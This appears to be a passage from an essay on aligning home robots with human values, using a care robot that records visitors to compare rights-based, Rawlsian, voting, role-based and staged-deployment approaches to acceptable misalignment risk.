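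People with different beliefs may already agree on some principles, such as human rights. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights forbids arbitrary interference with a person's "privacy, family, home or correspondence". The same right protects the neighbour from secret filming and the woman from officials who would tell her how to run her home. People who agree on this right can still disagree about what counts as arbitrary interference.

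John Rawls's veil of ignorance gives a more decisive answer. As in the crash examples, people choose a rule without knowing who they will be. Here they could be the owner or one of three regular visitors. Suppose that with secret recording, the owner gains 4 points and each visitor loses 3, for a total of −5. If the robot announces that it is recording and stops on request, the owner gains 3 and each visitor loses half a point, for a total of 1.5. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the four would choose the announcement. These numbers are invented, and an owner whose carer is stealing from her would value secrecy much more, because a thief who hears the announcement will wait until the robot leaves. That supports a narrow exception for suspected crimes, perhaps with approval from someone outside the household.

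Gabriel's third approach is to combine people's views through voting or a similar procedure. It has the same difficulties as the public experiments, including deciding who votes. If only robot owners could vote on recording, the result would probably favor them over visitors.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to help negotiate standards for each social role, so they would ask what role the robot has. A good home help doesn't secretly film guests, even if her employer asks her to. A security guard may film them, but people expect that of a guard and there is usually a sign. On this view, a robot sold to carry tea should not secretly record visitors, while one sold as a guard could record them openly.

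This explains well why the same recording can seem normal in a shop and creepy in a sitting room. It is less helpful when one machine has several roles, since a software update could turn the tea robot into a guard overnight. It also isn't clear who would negotiate for visitors, who are a different group in every home. A tenants' association or a carers' union could speak for some of them, though probably not for the grandson.

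Ethics Guides' *A/IS culture and context*, a page of extracts from the engineering association IEEE's guidance *Ethically Aligned Design*, also emphasises local norms. It recommends finding out which norms a community actually follows, including among its vulnerable and underrepresented members. An owner may personalise the layout of her kitchen or how often a care robot checks on her, but her wishes must not violate the norms of the wider community. Deciding which community counts is difficult. Her family may all be happy with the recordings, but the neighbour also has a say if the community is the block of flats.

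### Limited, justified and open to revision

van Lier and colleagues start from the claim that no machine will ever match human values completely. Values conflict and change, and engineers can't encode every exception. The authors therefore ask when the remaining risk of misalignment is acceptable, and give three conditions. The risk must be limited, the decision to tolerate it must be justified, and people must be able to revise that decision.

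They compare this with building a playground. Children will fall however carefully someone designs it, but a builder can lower the climbing frame and put something soft underneath. People would still want to know how often children fall, which children are most exposed, and whether the builder could reasonably have done more. The judgement may also need to change, because equipment that used to be safe has begun to burn children as summers get hotter.

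Whether a risk is limited depends on how likely the harm is, how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are and whether the harm is reversible. The woman's robot could limit the risk considerably by storing its recordings only in the flat and deleting them after a day, though nobody can reliably recall a recording once it leaks.

Whether a risk is justified depends on who bears it and who has the power to accept it. Here the woman gets most of the benefit, while her visitors bear most of the risk to privacy. McDermid and colleagues would count this against the robot, because they judge justice partly by whether some people benefit while others are harmed. They also want people to have meaningful choices about being affected, such as opting out. The neighbour can stay away or ask the robot to stop recording. The carer has less choice, since she may lose her job if she objects. Van Lier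 and colleagues point out that people may accept a technology only because they lack information or realistic alternatives. The carer's silence therefore wouldn't show that the recordings are fair.

The third condition matters because the risk can grow after the woman has made her choice. A recording that is only a blurry memory aid today could become searchable by face after a software update. A norm requiring a new decision whenever the robot gained such an ability would address this risk better than consent given once at the front door.

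To put the conditions into practice, van Lier and colleagues propose introducing learning robots in stages. Engineers would first make sure people could anticipate the robot's behaviour, and experts would decide where it is suitable. The robot would then work in an organisation, such as a hospital or museum, where staff and other stakeholders could observe what it learns and stop anything harmful. The behaviour they approved would set the limits for robots in private homes, and each owner could adapt her robot within those limits. These limits resemble the insulin pump's permitted range of targets, except that the people affected by the robot would help to set them.

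The proposal sensibly looks for problems before robots reach people's homes, since a hospital can withdraw a robot faster than a company can recall 10,000 from homes. But the paper leaves open who should oversee the stages and what legislation would make companies follow them. Hospital stakeholders may also be poor representatives of visitors to a flat. They might approve recording because the hospital has signs at the entrance, a complaints office and staff who delete old footage. The woman's flat has none of these, so the same permission would leave her neighbour less protected than a hospital visitor unless the robot itself announced the recording, took objections and deleted the footage.
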